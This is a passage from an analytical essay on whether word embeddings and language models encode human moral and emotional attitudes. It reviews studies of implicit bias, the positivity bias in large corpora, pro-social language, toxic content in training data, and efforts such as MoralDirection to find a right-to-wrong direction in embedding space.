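Text may reflect explicit attitudes, which people state, or implicit attitudes, which show in their reaction times. Charlesworth and Cunningham (2024), in *Echoes of Culture*, compared both kinds with word embeddings. According to a press release on the study, *New research finds biases encoded in language across cultures and history*, the comparison covered 55 topics, such as dogs and cats or love and money, and over 100,000 Americans. The embeddings came from contemporary English, 200 years of English books and 53 other languages. Those from contemporary English were strongly related to implicit attitudes but not to explicit ones. The correlations with implicit attitudes persisted across the two centuries of books and in most of the other languages.

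The participants were living Americans, yet books from the nineteenth century and texts in foreign languages also matched their reactions. Those texts can't have recorded the participants' own values. More likely, many of the preferences are old and widespread, or Americans learned them from a culture that older books helped to form. Either way, such a correlation is weak evidence that a corpus reflects the values of its own particular writers. (How far languages and groups differ is a question about whose values the text carries.)

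Bhatia and Walasek tested how well word vectors predict the average scores on 95 IATs, using about 200,000 responses. The original WEAT explained 13% of the variation between tests, and their own method explained 26%. They used people's pleasantness ratings of ordinary words to identify which features of a vector go with pleasantness, then estimated how pleasant each topic should be. Their method explained 55% of the variation for IATs that showed participants words, but only 12% for those that showed pictures.

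The same method explained at most 13% of the variation in any of 11 explicit measures. It best predicted what participants believed their culture thought, rather than what they themselves liked. Participants' stated preferences alone explained 24% of the variation in implicit attitudes, and adding text raised this to 41%.

*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argued that the WEAT measures a mixture of explicit and implicit bias, because people write down both opinions they hold openly and associations they don't notice. The newer results suggest that it measures mostly implicit bias, at least for the topics psychologists have chosen.

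This is a problem for the argument from language, because approval of fairness is a stated belief. If a person believes in treating everyone equally but reacts faster to one group's names, word vectors are more likely to match the reaction than the belief. So word vectors are a poor record of considered values on topics where people's reactions and beliefs differ.

People's quick reactions to sharing and stealing probably agree with their considered judgments. Bhatia and Walasek make a similar point about common, uncontroversial words. They also found that text predicts implicit attitudes better where people feel cultural pressure to think a certain way. Most people feel strong pressure to disapprove of theft, so text may follow attitudes especially closely on that topic. Applying the finding to theft extrapolates from tests on other topics, but it is the most encouraging result for step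 2 in this literature.

Associations are also a poor guide to behaviour, even in people. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which participants' implicit bias on the IAT did not predict how well they cooperated. Critics have questioned whether the test predicts individual behaviour at all. Bhatia and Walasek avoid most of that dispute by averaging over many people, but their averages are still of reaction times rather than decisions.

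According to the press release, "large AI language models like ChatGPT" pick up these associations, but *Echoes of Culture* used word embeddings. Bai and colleagues (2025) tested language models directly in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, using a prompt-based word association test. They report that models, like people, can pass tests of explicit bias and still form biased associations.

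### Moral concerns in everyday writing

Izzidien and colleagues support step 2 by citing *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (Kennedy and colleagues, 2021). Kennedy and colleagues collected 107,798 Facebook status updates from 2,691 English speakers. The same people filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much they value care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Kennedy and colleagues then tried to predict each person's answers from their posts.

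Language predicted all five concerns, but not equally well. It predicted 21% of the variation between people in concern for purity and only 4% in concern for fairness, the lowest of the five. The 4% corresponds to a correlation of 0.2. Guessing a person's concern for fairness from the posts would produce errors only about 2% smaller than guessing the average for everybody. For purity, the errors would be about 11% smaller.

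Four per cent is far too little to support the premise that language reflects people's commitment to fairness. But it doesn't refute the premise either, because the study measures differences between people and step 2 concerns what they have in common. If all 2,691 participants had condemned cheating equally strongly, both in the questionnaire and on Facebook, there would have been no variation to predict, and the result would have been zero. Posts could also reveal who cares about purity without praising any pure act, for example if religious people mention church more often. The study shows that a person's moral concerns leave traces in what they write, but not that writers put fair acts next to words of praise.

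Matsuo, Du and Sasahara (2021), in *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use*, found a more favourable result in Japan. They counted words from a Japanese dictionary of moral terms in people's tweets and found that concern for fairness predicted the use of moral language. The study was exploratory, and a count of moral words can show that people bring up a subject but not which side they take.

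People also make fewer moral remarks than they think. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) asked Americans what share of their conversations touched on morality, and the average estimate was 21.5%. Other participants wore devices that recorded short snippets of their days. Of 50,961 snippets from 542 people, only 4.7% had moral content, and the share in Facebook posts was 2.2%. The annotators were fairly generous, counting "I love you" as an example of care.

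If the web resembled Facebook, a corpus of 840 billion words would contain about 18 billion words of moral text, so models would still have plenty to learn from. But these figures suggest that most sentences containing "give", "help" or "take" express no judgement of the act. Any approval or disapproval encoded in the vectors for such verbs must therefore come partly from sentences about something else.

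### The company a verb keeps

Semantic prosody is linguists' term for the pleasant or unpleasant colouring that a word takes on from the words it usually appears with. The standard example is "cause". People rate it as neutral, at 5.1 on a scale from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant), but the nouns that most often follow it include "death", "damage", "pain" and "cancer". People rate "restore" at 5.9, and the words it usually appears with include "order", "confidence", "health" and "peace".

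Hauser and Schwarz (2022), in *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, tested whether people absorb a word's positive or negative associations from the words that usually appear near it. They chose four verbs with near-neutral ratings but mostly pleasant neighbours ("gain", "guarantee", "restore" and "provide") and four with mostly unpleasant neighbours ("cause", "commit", "ease" and "peddle"). In the first experiment, 78 students saw one of these verbs for a fifth of a second, then judged whether a noun such as "sunshine" or "greed" was positive or negative. If a verb brings something bad to mind, people should judge a negative noun faster after seeing it.

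Students recognised nouns slightly faster after verbs whose usual neighbours matched the nouns in pleasantness. They recognised negative nouns in 659 milliseconds after a verb with unpleasant neighbours and in 675 after one with pleasant neighbours. Positive nouns took 655 milliseconds after a verb with unpleasant neighbours and 629 after one with pleasant neighbours. In a second experiment, 89 students judged pictures instead of nouns, and the differences grew to about 40 milliseconds. Control verbs with similar pleasantness ratings but no such neighbours did not have this effect, so small differences in the verbs' own pleasantness probably don't explain it.

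These experiments come closer to step 2 than the tests with flowers and names, because they use verbs. They suggest that people respond to a word's usual context even when they call the word neutral. However, they tested only eight verbs. They also did not change anyone's exposure to language, so Hauser and Schwarz acknowledge that people's existing associations could instead shape how they use the verbs.

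"Ease" is one of the verbs with unpleasant neighbours, which is a problem for step 4. Easing somebody's pain is a pro-social act, but people mostly ease things that are bad, so the verb often appears near words like "pain" and "tension". Many other words for helping have the same problem, because people rescue others from fires and forgive them for insults. "Gain" has pleasant neighbours, but people can also gain by swindling others. When Hauser and Schwarz checked their verbs in word2vec, the four with unpleasant neighbours were, as a group, closer to words such as "filth" and "death" than to words such as "health" and "love".

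Word vectors can therefore mix the value of an act with the value of the situation that calls for it. This is most likely on a scale from harm to benefit, since writers mention harm when they describe somebody relieving it. A scale from irresponsible to responsible should have less of this problem, because a writer describing a rescue from a fire will often mention the fire but has little reason to call the rescuer irresponsible.

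## How positive and how pro-social large bodies of text are

Positivity bias, the finding that positive words outnumber negative ones, is easy to test because it needs only a corpus and people to rate words. The psychologists Boucher and Osgood proposed in 1969 that humans tend to "look on (and talk about) the bright side of life" (quoted in *Sentiment Analysis of Children and Youth Literature*). They called this the Pollyanna hypothesis, after the heroine of a 1913 novel who finds something to be glad about in every situation. It predicts that people everywhere use positive words more often, more diversely and more easily than negative ones. Boucher and Osgood could support it only with small studies from several cultures.

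### Positive words in English

In *Positivity of the English language*, Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2012) tested the hypothesis on four large corpora. They took the 5,000 most frequent words from each, which gave 10,222 different words. They paid people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate how each word made them feel, from 1 (least happy) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (most happy). Each word got 50 ratings. "Laughter" had the highest average, 8.50, and "terrorist" the lowest, 1.30.

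| Corpus | Size | Share of the 5,000 words rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Books, 1520–2008 | 361 billion words | 78.80% |
| *The New York Times*, 1987–2007 | 1.02 billion words | 78.38% |
| Twitter | 821 million tweets | 72.00% |
| Music lyrics, 1960–2007 | 58.6 million words | 64.14% |

These figures count each word in the vocabulary once, however often it appears in the text. For books, 3,940 of the 5,000 words scored above 5, with "the" counting as much as "celebration". The cut-off is crude, since "it" (5.02) counts as positive and "the" (4.98) as negative. But Kloumann and colleagues also compared words at increasing distances from 5, and positive words outnumbered negative ones at every distance.

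### Ten languages

Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, extended the work to 24 corpora in ten languages, including books, tweets, web pages, subtitles, news and lyrics. They chose about 10,000 common words per language and paid native speakers to rate them on the same scale by clicking on cartoon faces. Each word received 50 ratings, about five million in all. The median score was above 5 in every corpus.

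Dodds and colleagues graph the medians and the shares of positive words but don't list the values. They do publish a straight line for each corpus, fitted to the words' scores against their frequency rank (1 for the most common word, 2 for the next and so on). The line's height at rank 2,500 is a reasonable estimate of the average score of the 5,000 most common words, and the table gives this estimate for all 24 corpora.

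| Language | Web pages | Books | Twitter | Film and TV subtitles | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5.96 | 5.84 | 5.86 | | |
| Portuguese | 5.86 | | 5.67 | | |
| English | | 5.54 | 5.48 | | *New York Times* 5.51, lyrics 5.30 |
| French | 5.57 | 5.43 | 5.48 | | |
| German | 5.56 | 5.45 | 5.52 | | |
| Russian | | 5.38 | 5.46 | 5.39 | |
| Indonesian | | | 5.40 | 5.40 | |
| Arabic | | | | 5.40 | |
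| Korean | | | 5.35 | 5.17 | |
| Chinese | | 5.17 | | | |

The averages are all between 5 and 6, so the typical common word is only mildly pleasant on a scale where "laughter" scores 8.50.

The differences between languages may come more from the raters than from the vocabularies. Mexicans rated the Spanish words, and people in China rated the Chinese ones. Dodds and colleagues also compared words that stayed the same when translated into another language and back. People mostly agreed on which words were happier, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 between languages, but they used the scale differently. By the line fitted to Spanish and Chinese, a word that Chinese raters score at 5.17 would get 1.58 × 5.17 − 2.30 = 5.87 from the Mexican raters. That is about the average for Spanish, so nearly the whole gap between the top and bottom of the table could come from the raters. Because raters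 used the scale differently, 5 is not the same neutral point everywhere, so "universal" is a slightly stronger word than the data justify.

The column for web pages matters most for language models, which learn largely from the web. In all four languages with a web corpus, that corpus was the most positive. A likely reason is that many websites are selling something. A hotel that describes its rooms as perfect raises the count of positive words without praising anyone's conduct.

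### Are common words happier?

Kloumann et al. and Dodds et al. found that text is positive because the vocabulary contains more positive words than negative ones, and argued that a word's happiness is largely independent of how common it is. Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2012), in *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, argued that text is positive because people use positive words more often.

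Garcia and colleagues used three existing lists of words rated from -1 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant). The lists had 1,034 words in English, 2,902 in German and 1,034 in Spanish. The psychologists who compiled them had chosen words from across the whole range, so the average ratings were close to 0. When Garcia and colleagues weighted each word by its frequency in a trillion-word crawl of the web, the average rose from 0.05 to 0.31 in English, from 0.02 to 0.20 in German and from -0.07 to 0.24 in Spanish.

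Their title refers to information in a technical sense. If a word makes up a proportion P(w) of all text, its information content is

I(w) = −log P(w)

so rare words carry more information than common ones. The correlation between pleasantness and information content was -0.37 in English, -0.33 in German and -0.40 in Spanish. Garcia and colleagues also distrusted the survey by Kloumann and colleagues, which did not report any screening for careless raters. They suspected that people who are unsure tend to agree with whatever a survey suggests, and that people asked about happiness prefer to seem happy.

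The dispute resumed in 2015, when Garcia and colleagues published a letter criticising the ten-language study. Dodds and colleagues responded in *Reply to Garcia et al* (2015), and their answers to the first two objections are convincing.

One objection was that function words, which mainly serve a grammatical role, should be neutral but had scored above 5 on average, suggesting that the survey had inflated the ratings. Dodds and colleagues replied that the list of function words included "greatest" (7.26) and "worst" (2.10), while neutral words such as "the" and "to" had scored 4.98. Another objection was that the median rating in their survey was 0.28 higher than in a survey of 13,915 English words, the same set that Bhatia and Walasek used to predict attitudes. But the two surveys covered different sets of words. For the words in both, the medians differed by only 0.07, far less than the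 half point by which the average English word exceeds neutral.

The third objection was about word frequency. Dodds and colleagues had plotted happiness against frequency rank and found almost no trend, but Garcia and colleagues plotted it against the logarithm of frequency and found that common words were happier. In English Google Books, happiness rises by 0.089 points for every tenfold increase in frequency. When rank is used instead, the most common word is expected to score about 0.15 points higher than the 5,000th.

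Dodds and colleagues defend using rank instead of frequency, but their own figures suggest that the two sides disagree because they included different words. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the words, so switching between rank and the logarithm of frequency can change its sign but not its size. That choice therefore can't explain why its size was 0.201 in the analysis by Garcia and colleagues and 0.013 in the one by Dodds and colleagues. Garcia and colleagues had looked up the merged English list in Google Books, so their data contained words that are common on Twitter but rare in books, such as "lolz" and "bieber". The vocabularies of Twitter and song lyrics are less positive than that of books, so adding their words at the rare end would make rare words look less happy. Dodds and colleagues are probably right about this corpus.

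But the 2012 result doesn't depend on the merged list, and it may still hold for strongly emotional words. A few cheerful words are extremely common. In tweets from American counties, "lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive emotion words that the LIWC dictionary picked up, according to *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*. So most of the vocabulary can show little trend while a few happy words still make up much of the positive language in running text. Language models train on running text, so the count weighted by word frequency is more relevant here, but both counts are positive on balance.

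The county tweets also show that word counts can be a misleading measure of a population's mood. The most frequent positive words were more common in counties where people reported lower well-being. LIWC's score had a correlation of -0.13 with happiness in Gallup polls when these words were included, and 0.13 when they were removed.

### Change over time and bad news

American writing has also become slightly less positive over time. Iliev and colleagues (2016) counted how often 907 positive and negative words appeared in 1.3 million American books published between 1800 and 2000. IFLScience's *American English is becoming less positive* reports that the ratio of positive to negative words fell from almost 2:1 to 1.6:1, which means the positive share of these words fell from about 66% to 62%. *The New York Times* showed a similar trend between 1851 and 2015.

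The 907 words are probably LIWC's list of emotional words, since the 2007 version has exactly that many entries. According to the reply by Dodds and colleagues, 407 of those are positive and 500 negative. If Iliev and colleagues did use that list, positive words were used almost twice as often as negative ones even though the list has fewer of them, which supports the claim of Garcia and colleagues that people use positive words more often.

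The make-up of an expert's word list reveals little about a language. *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) mentions a list, known as OL, that has nearly twice as many negative words as positive ones. Counting its entries would misleadingly suggest that English is mostly negative.

Some kinds of writing are gloomier than others. Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022) scored 23 million headlines from 47 American news outlets and found that they became more negative between 2000 and 2019. One reason may be that negative headlines attract readers. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed experiments in which the website Upworthy tested different headlines for the same story, and found that an extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%. Headlines may therefore reflect what editors expect people to click on more than what writers or readers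 value.

### Why positive words are not pro-social words

Kloumann and colleagues conclude from their counts that "in our stories and writings we tend toward prosocial communication". In a preprint of their ten-language study, Dodds and colleagues (2014) went further and suggested that the positivity bias might be linked to the spread of human rights and the decline of violence. That sentence is not in the published version, and nothing in the data supported it.

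The raters scored how happy a word made them feel, not whether they approved of an act. The survey's own sample word, "sunshine", is pleasant but does not describe helping anyone. The function words "billion" (7.56) and "million" (7.38) scored higher than "equality" (7.08), and "me" (6.58) scored higher than "we" (6.38). By these ratings, the vocabulary is positive but not especially pro-social.

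Text can also be pro-social without being positive. "Apologise" names a pro-social act, but people apologise when something has gone wrong, and few would call it a happy word. "No" scored 3.48 and "against" 3.40, although refusing to join in a theft and speaking against a bully are both admirable. A corpus of apologies and refusals to do wrong could easily score lower than a corpus of boasts.

*Has Psychology Become More Positive?* examined abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2017. It counted words for positive emotions separately from words for good character, because a text can be positive in a moral sense without being cheerful.

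### Counts of helping and moral language

Researchers have also built lists of pro-social words. LIWC now has a category for them, and *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) gives "help", "care", "thank" and "please" as examples. The most prominent study of this kind, *A decline in prosocial language helps explain public disapproval* (Frimer, Aquino and colleagues, 2015), analysed all 124 million words spoken in the US House of Representatives between 1996 and 2014. It measured how often members used any of 127 pro-social words or word stems (the number given in The Journalist's Resource's summary), such as "assist".

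Members of Congress used pro-social words 19% less often in 2014 than in 2002, while public approval of Congress fell by 75%, according to Pacific Standard's *The Missing Words that Help Explain Congress’ Low Approval Ratings*. Frimer and colleagues think the change in language caused part of the fall in approval. That is hard to establish from two trends in one country, because many other things about Congress changed over the same years.

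In the University of Manitoba's *Decline in prosocial language helps explain public disapproval of US Congress*, the words that best predicted approval of Congress were "gentle", "involve", "educate", "contribute", "concerned", "give", "tolerate", "trust" and "cooperate". Several of these are not cheerful words, since people are concerned about problems and tolerate things they dislike. This is further evidence that counting pro-social words measures something different from counting positive ones.

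A pro-social word still does not guarantee a pro-social meaning. A word count includes the "give" in "We must not give them another cent" and the "contribute" in "contribute to a disaster." Frimer and colleagues start from the observation that talking about helping others makes a person seem warm and wins approval. This suggests that listeners value helpfulness, which would support step 2 of the argument from language, the claim that people's language reflects what they approve of. But it also gives unhelpful politicians a reason to use pro-social words.

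Lists of moral words have a worse problem, because many mix virtues with vices. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) reproduces entries from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list that researchers use to find moral language in text. The entries for care include "compassion", "protect" and "peace" but also "cruel", "killer" and "abuse". The entries for fairness include "honesty" and "impartial" but also "bigot" and "favoritism". A charity's annual report and the record of a murder trial could therefore both contain many words from the list.

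Atari and colleagues found moral content in only a few per cent of conversation snippets and Facebook posts. The table shows a large majority of positive words for English, but the balance within that small moral part could be different.

### Hateful text in training corpora

Training corpora also contain hostile writing. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) ran an automatic toxicity detector over two collections of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The detector rated 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText as more likely toxic than not, and 4.3% of those in a sample of WebText, the corpus OpenAI used to train GPT-2. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) applied three hate speech detection methods to a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to build many training corpora. The methods flagged roughly 4 to 6% of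 the pages.

These audits are several years old, and each rate depends on the detector and its threshold, so they are only a rough guide to the data behind current models. Still, a few per cent of a corpus with hundreds of billions of words is billions of words. If moral language is about as common on the web as on Facebook, that could well be as much as all the moral language in the corpus.

Filtering removes some of it, along with much else. The developers of C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of obscenities and slurs. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, looked at a sample of the deleted pages and found that less than a third were mainly sexual. Others were about medicine or law. (Such filters also remove some groups' writing more than others'.)

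A blocklist cannot distinguish a page that insults people from one that quotes the insult to condemn it, so it deletes both. This removes hateful text, but also some of the clearest examples of people blaming others for it. A corpus filtered this way would score as more positive in a word count, but a model trained on it might learn less about what people think of slurs.

### Reporting bias

Word counts are also a poor guide to how often things happen. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) pointed out in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* that people write about what is unusual or important and leave out what everyone takes for granted. In the web text they examined, "murdered" was several times as common as "blinked", although blinking is far more common than murder. They called this mismatch "reporting bias".

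The ratings by Kloumann and colleagues show the same bias. "War", "cancer", "murder", "terrorist" and "rape" are all among the 5,000 most common words in *The New York Times*. Text probably overstates crime. It probably also understates ordinary honesty and helpfulness, because people rarely report that a shopkeeper gave the correct change or that a commuter held a door open.

That reader might still have a good idea of what people approve of, because an act can appear often and attract blame almost every time, as robbery does in the imagined archive of court reports. Many murder reports give a model more evidence that people condemn murder. We therefore can't tell where hostile acts lie in the embeddings just by counting the hostile words in a corpus.

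In the toy corpus that introduced difference vectors, "slur" appeared once near "glad" and nine times near "angry", and it scored -0.62 on the scale from punishment to reward. If people wrote about slurs a hundred times as often in the same tone, the counts would be 100 and 900, but the score would still be -0.62 because cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of a vector.

A general surplus of cheerful words does shift the scores, however. Suppose people used "glad" more often in everything they wrote, so that every count near "glad" tripled. The counts would become (24, 2) for "thank", (3, 9) for "slur", (27, 1) for "reward" and (6, 8) for "punishment", and the difference vector would be (21, -7). "Thank" would now score 0.92 instead of 0.51, and "slur" would score exactly 0, even though attitudes to slurs had not changed. Word2vec and GloVe partly correct for how common each neighbouring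 word is, so the shift in real embeddings should be smaller.

Garcia and colleagues warned of the same problem for sentiment analysers, the programs that score text from negative to positive. Many of these treat 0 as neutral, but emotional words on the web averaged between 0.2 and 0.3. A text that scores 0.1 is therefore rated positive even though it is less positive than usual for the web. Scores on a fairness scale need the same caution. A score above zero for "share" could arise because the corpus is generally positive, but a higher score for "share" than for "steal" is much harder to explain that way, since both verbs come from the same text.

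## The search for a right-and-wrong direction in language models

Several research groups have looked for a more general test than comparing two verbs such as "share" and "steal". They have searched for a moral direction, a line through embedding space that orders acts from wrong to right. The earliest attempts came from the Technical University of Darmstadt between 2019 and 2021 and used models that are now very old. They still matter because later work on fairness borrowed from them, and because the group published enough detail to show where the "moral" part came from.

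### The Moral Choice Machine

Jentzsch and colleagues built the Moral Choice Machine in 2019. Members of the same group described it again that year in a follow-up, *BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019). The program puts an action into ten questions, such as "Should I kill?", "Is it okay to kill?" and "Is it polite to kill?". Each question comes with a yes answer and a no answer ("Yes, you should" and "No, you should not"). A sentence encoder turns them all into vectors, and the program calculates

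score = cos(question, yes answer) − cos(question, no answer)

and averages the result over the ten questions. A positive score means that the questions are closer to the yes answers. Nobody gives the program a list of wrong acts. It relies on the idea that, if writers mostly condemn killing, a question about killing will end up closer to a refusal.

The first version used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, trained mainly on Wikipedia but also on forums and news pages. As expected, "smile" scored above zero (0.034) and "murder" below it (-0.051). But the order among the bad verbs made little sense, since "damage" (-0.066) and "slur" (-0.056) both scored worse than "murder". Among longer phrases, "pursue the truth" (-0.048) scored slightly worse than "kill people" (-0.047). When Schramowski and colleagues switched to Sentence-BERT, a sentence encoder based on Google's BERT model, the scores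 spread out more. However, "waste time" was now the worst phrase, and "kill people" was not among the ten worst.

### Where the good and bad verbs came from

To test the program, the group needed verbs that were clearly good or clearly bad. They chose these with a set of Google's word vectors rather than by asking people. They gave each verb the score that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had used for flowers and insects, based on one list of positive words and one of negative words. The 50 highest-scoring verbs became the "Dos" and the 50 lowest-scoring became the "Don'ts".

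So the verbs were ranked by their association with pleasant and unpleasant words. The follow-up prints both word lists, which it attributes to earlier studies of such associations. Like the lists used for flowers and insects, these mix moral words with words that are merely pleasant or unpleasant, such as "vacation" and "vomit".

The resulting verbs are about what one would expect from such a ranking. The Dos include "thank" and "comfort", but also "brunch", "picnic", "sightsee" and "sparkle". "Help" and "share" are missing. The Don'ts include "murder" and "torture", but also "rot", "stink" and "suppurate", while "steal", "cheat" and "lie" are missing. Schramowski and colleagues explain that "exculpate", which means to clear somebody of blame, is a Don't because it tends to appear in texts about wrongdoing. The same problem put "ease" near words for pain.

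The group offered two checks on the lists, and neither separates morality from pleasantness. The first was a sentiment dictionary, AFINN, which matched the lists but rates only how positive or negative words are. The second was the correlation between the verbs' pleasantness scores and their yes-minus-no scores, which was 0.73 with the Universal Sentence Encoder and 0.88 with Sentence-BERT. The group took the increase as a sign that BERT had the better moral compass, but a program that judged verbs only by their pleasantness would also have done very well on this test. The 100 verbs also came only from the two ends of the ranking, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

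Izzidien later reused verbs from this work, so their origin also matters for the attempts to sort fair verbs from unfair ones.

### MoralDirection, step by step

*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) replaced the yes and no answers with a single line through the embedding space, called MoralDirection.

They started with 64 verbs. About three-eighths were agreeable ("smile", "thank", "comfort"), as many were nasty ("kill", "bully", "misinform"), and the rest were a mixture that included "eat", "help" and "steal". They put each verb into the ten questions, turned the questions into vectors with Sentence-BERT and averaged them, so that each verb had one vector. Then they ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the 64 vectors. The first component, m, is the direction along which the verbs differ most. The moral score of any phrase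 with vector u is its position along that direction:

score = u · m

Finally, they divided every score by the size of the score for "kill people", so that this phrase gets -1.

PCA doesn't identify which end of a component is good, so someone has to decide by looking at the verbs. In the 2019 version, the pleasant verbs happened to have negative scores, so the researchers read the scale in reverse.

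The first component explained 25.64% of the variance. Schramowski and colleagues call this "the majority", but it is only about a quarter, though the first component was clearly the strongest. The second and third had almost no correlation with people's moral answers (0.03 and -0.01). With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the first component explained only 12.11% and the second 7.86%, so no single direction stood out.

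To compare the model's scores with human judgement, the group asked people 117 yes-or-no questions, such as whether one should kill time and whether one should help a thief. The scores correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 online participants from ten countries. This is a strong result for a method that used no human answers to these questions. But it is a weaker test on new material than it seems, because the group had also used nearly all the questionnaire's bare verbs to define the direction, and most of the longer phrases were built from those verbs.

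A harder test used 966 pairs of statements from an existing benchmark. MoralDirection scored the acceptable statement higher in 813 pairs (84.16%), while guessing would get about 483 right. In one pair, somebody "shot a gun" at a paper target in one statement and at a person in the other, so the score has to depend on more than the verb. But shooting a person is also more unpleasant than shooting a target, so this test doesn't show whether the score reflects wrongness or unpleasantness either.

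### Where the scores go wrong

The published scores for single phrases reveal more than the correlations. In the table, 1 means everybody said yes and -1 means everybody said no.

| Action | MoralDirection | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | -1.0 | -1.0 | -0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stealing | -0.6 | -0.8 | -0.7 |
| Eating | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | -0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
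| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | -0.2 | -0.7 | -0.6 |

The model succeeds on "killing time", which a table with one vector per word would have trouble separating from "killing people". Its score for "helping a thief" at least has the correct sign. But it scores eating meat about the same as stealing, although the students were evenly split on eating meat and the online participants mostly approved of it.

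People approve of "helping old people" about as much as of helping in general, yet adding "old people" cuts the model's score from 0.5 to 0.1. This drop is hard to explain if the score measures morality. It might make sense if the score measures pleasantness and texts about old age often mention illness and loneliness, but this is a guess that nobody seems to have tested. The 2019 version made a similar mistake with travel, rating going to the United States as fine but going to Germany as not. The group suspected that historical material in Wikipedia was the cause. Articles about wars can give "Germany" unpleasant associations without suggesting that it is wrong to go there.

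### How much the choice of verbs contributes

Schramowski and colleagues also repeated the analysis three times, each time with 64 verbs drawn at random from the 1,000 most common English verbs. The correlations with the students' answers were 0.64, 0.60 and -0.01.

Two of the three draws produced a moderate correlation although nobody had picked the verbs for being good or bad. So the sentence vectors do contain something that goes with people's moral answers, and it can be one of the largest differences among ordinary verbs. In the third draw, which included "telephone", "knit" and "evaluate", the largest difference was evidently something else. (Three draws are too few to say how often that would happen.)

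But the researchers' choice of verbs contributes a lot to the result, raising the variation explained from 41%, 36% or nothing to 61%. PCA finds the direction along which its input varies most. If someone picked 24 verbs from cookery books and 24 from court reports, the first component would probably separate the cookery verbs from the court verbs. The Darmstadt group picked 24 pleasant verbs and 24 unpleasant ones, so although the PCA received no labels, the selection supplied much of the information that labels would have.

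The group defended their selection by repeating the PCA with a second, non-overlapping set of Dos and Don'ts. The two directions had a correlation of 0.92. This shows that the exact verbs matter little, but not that the direction is moral, since both sets come from the same ranking by pleasantness.

### What the group claimed for it

Schramowski and colleagues were more careful about the meaning of the scores than their title suggests. They say that the scores mirror the norms of an unknown group of people, those who happened to write the training text, and that the model offers no view of what is actually right and should not give moral advice. BERT learned mostly from English books and the English Wikipedia, so they expected it to reflect English-speaking cultures. (Others have since looked for moral directions in models of other languages.)

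They proposed one practical use for MoralDirection, as a filter on GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. The filter removed possible next words whenever the text began to score badly. With prompts that were already toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 71% to 31%. Because the filter worked from outside GPT-2, this is evidence that the score recognises toxic text, not that GPT-2 had a moral sense.

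Talat and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the wider project of building programs that give a moral verdict on any text. They would rather researchers concentrate on how people use language technology and who is accountable for it. Their objection applies to such programs, and much less to using moral scores to find out what a model has learned.

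### Several moral directions in newer models

Sentence-BERT does not write text, and its developers had trained it further on sentence pairs labelled by people, so MoralDirection can't show what a model learns from predicting text alone. Studies from 2026 can test this because they include base models, which are trained only to predict text. The studies examine hidden states, the vectors that a model passes from layer to layer. Because this requires access to the model's internals, they use open models, with up to about 70 billion parameters.

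Most of these studies find a direction by averaging a model's hidden states for one group of texts and subtracting the average for another group, as with "reward" minus "punishment". The choice of groups explains much of the apparent disagreement over whether models have one moral direction or several.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looked for separate directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 models, seven of them base models. The researchers derived each direction from about 200 short scenarios, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. All five directions worked in all seven base models, although some only barely. The weakest ranked a relevant post above an irrelevant one little more than 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

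When the researchers added the direction for a moral concern to a model's hidden state, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire shifted towards that concern, roughly in proportion to the amount added. This held for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern.

The study interprets these results as support for the theory that morality has several separate parts. But it obtained the direction for each moral concern by subtracting scenarios about other concerns, or about breaches of social convention. All of these scenarios describe somebody doing something wrong, so the subtraction removes most of the wrongness they share and leaves mainly the differences between kinds of wrongdoing. This method was therefore unlikely to find a general direction from wrong to right.

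*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* instead compared sentences about a moral concern with neutral sentences on the same topic. Its six directions were cited earlier as evidence against a pure valence reading, but they also share a component. Their average cosine is about 0.26, far above the 0.013 for six non-moral distinctions such as tense, topic and sentiment. The shared component could be moral, or it could arise because moral sentences are usually more emotional than neutral ones. A control set of emotional but non-moral sentences would distinguish these explanations, but the paper only proposes this control and does not run it.

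### One general direction from bad to good

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, compared moral differences with non-moral ones, a kind of control that the earlier work lacked. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in only one to three tokens. The moral pairs contrast actions such as comforting and mocking a crying child. A second group contrasts prudence, manners, taste or evidence, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party. A third group describes things, such as a harvest after steady rain or after drought. Five people who did not know the purpose of the pairs rated them, and 227 pairs passed. The study tested 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, half of them base models.

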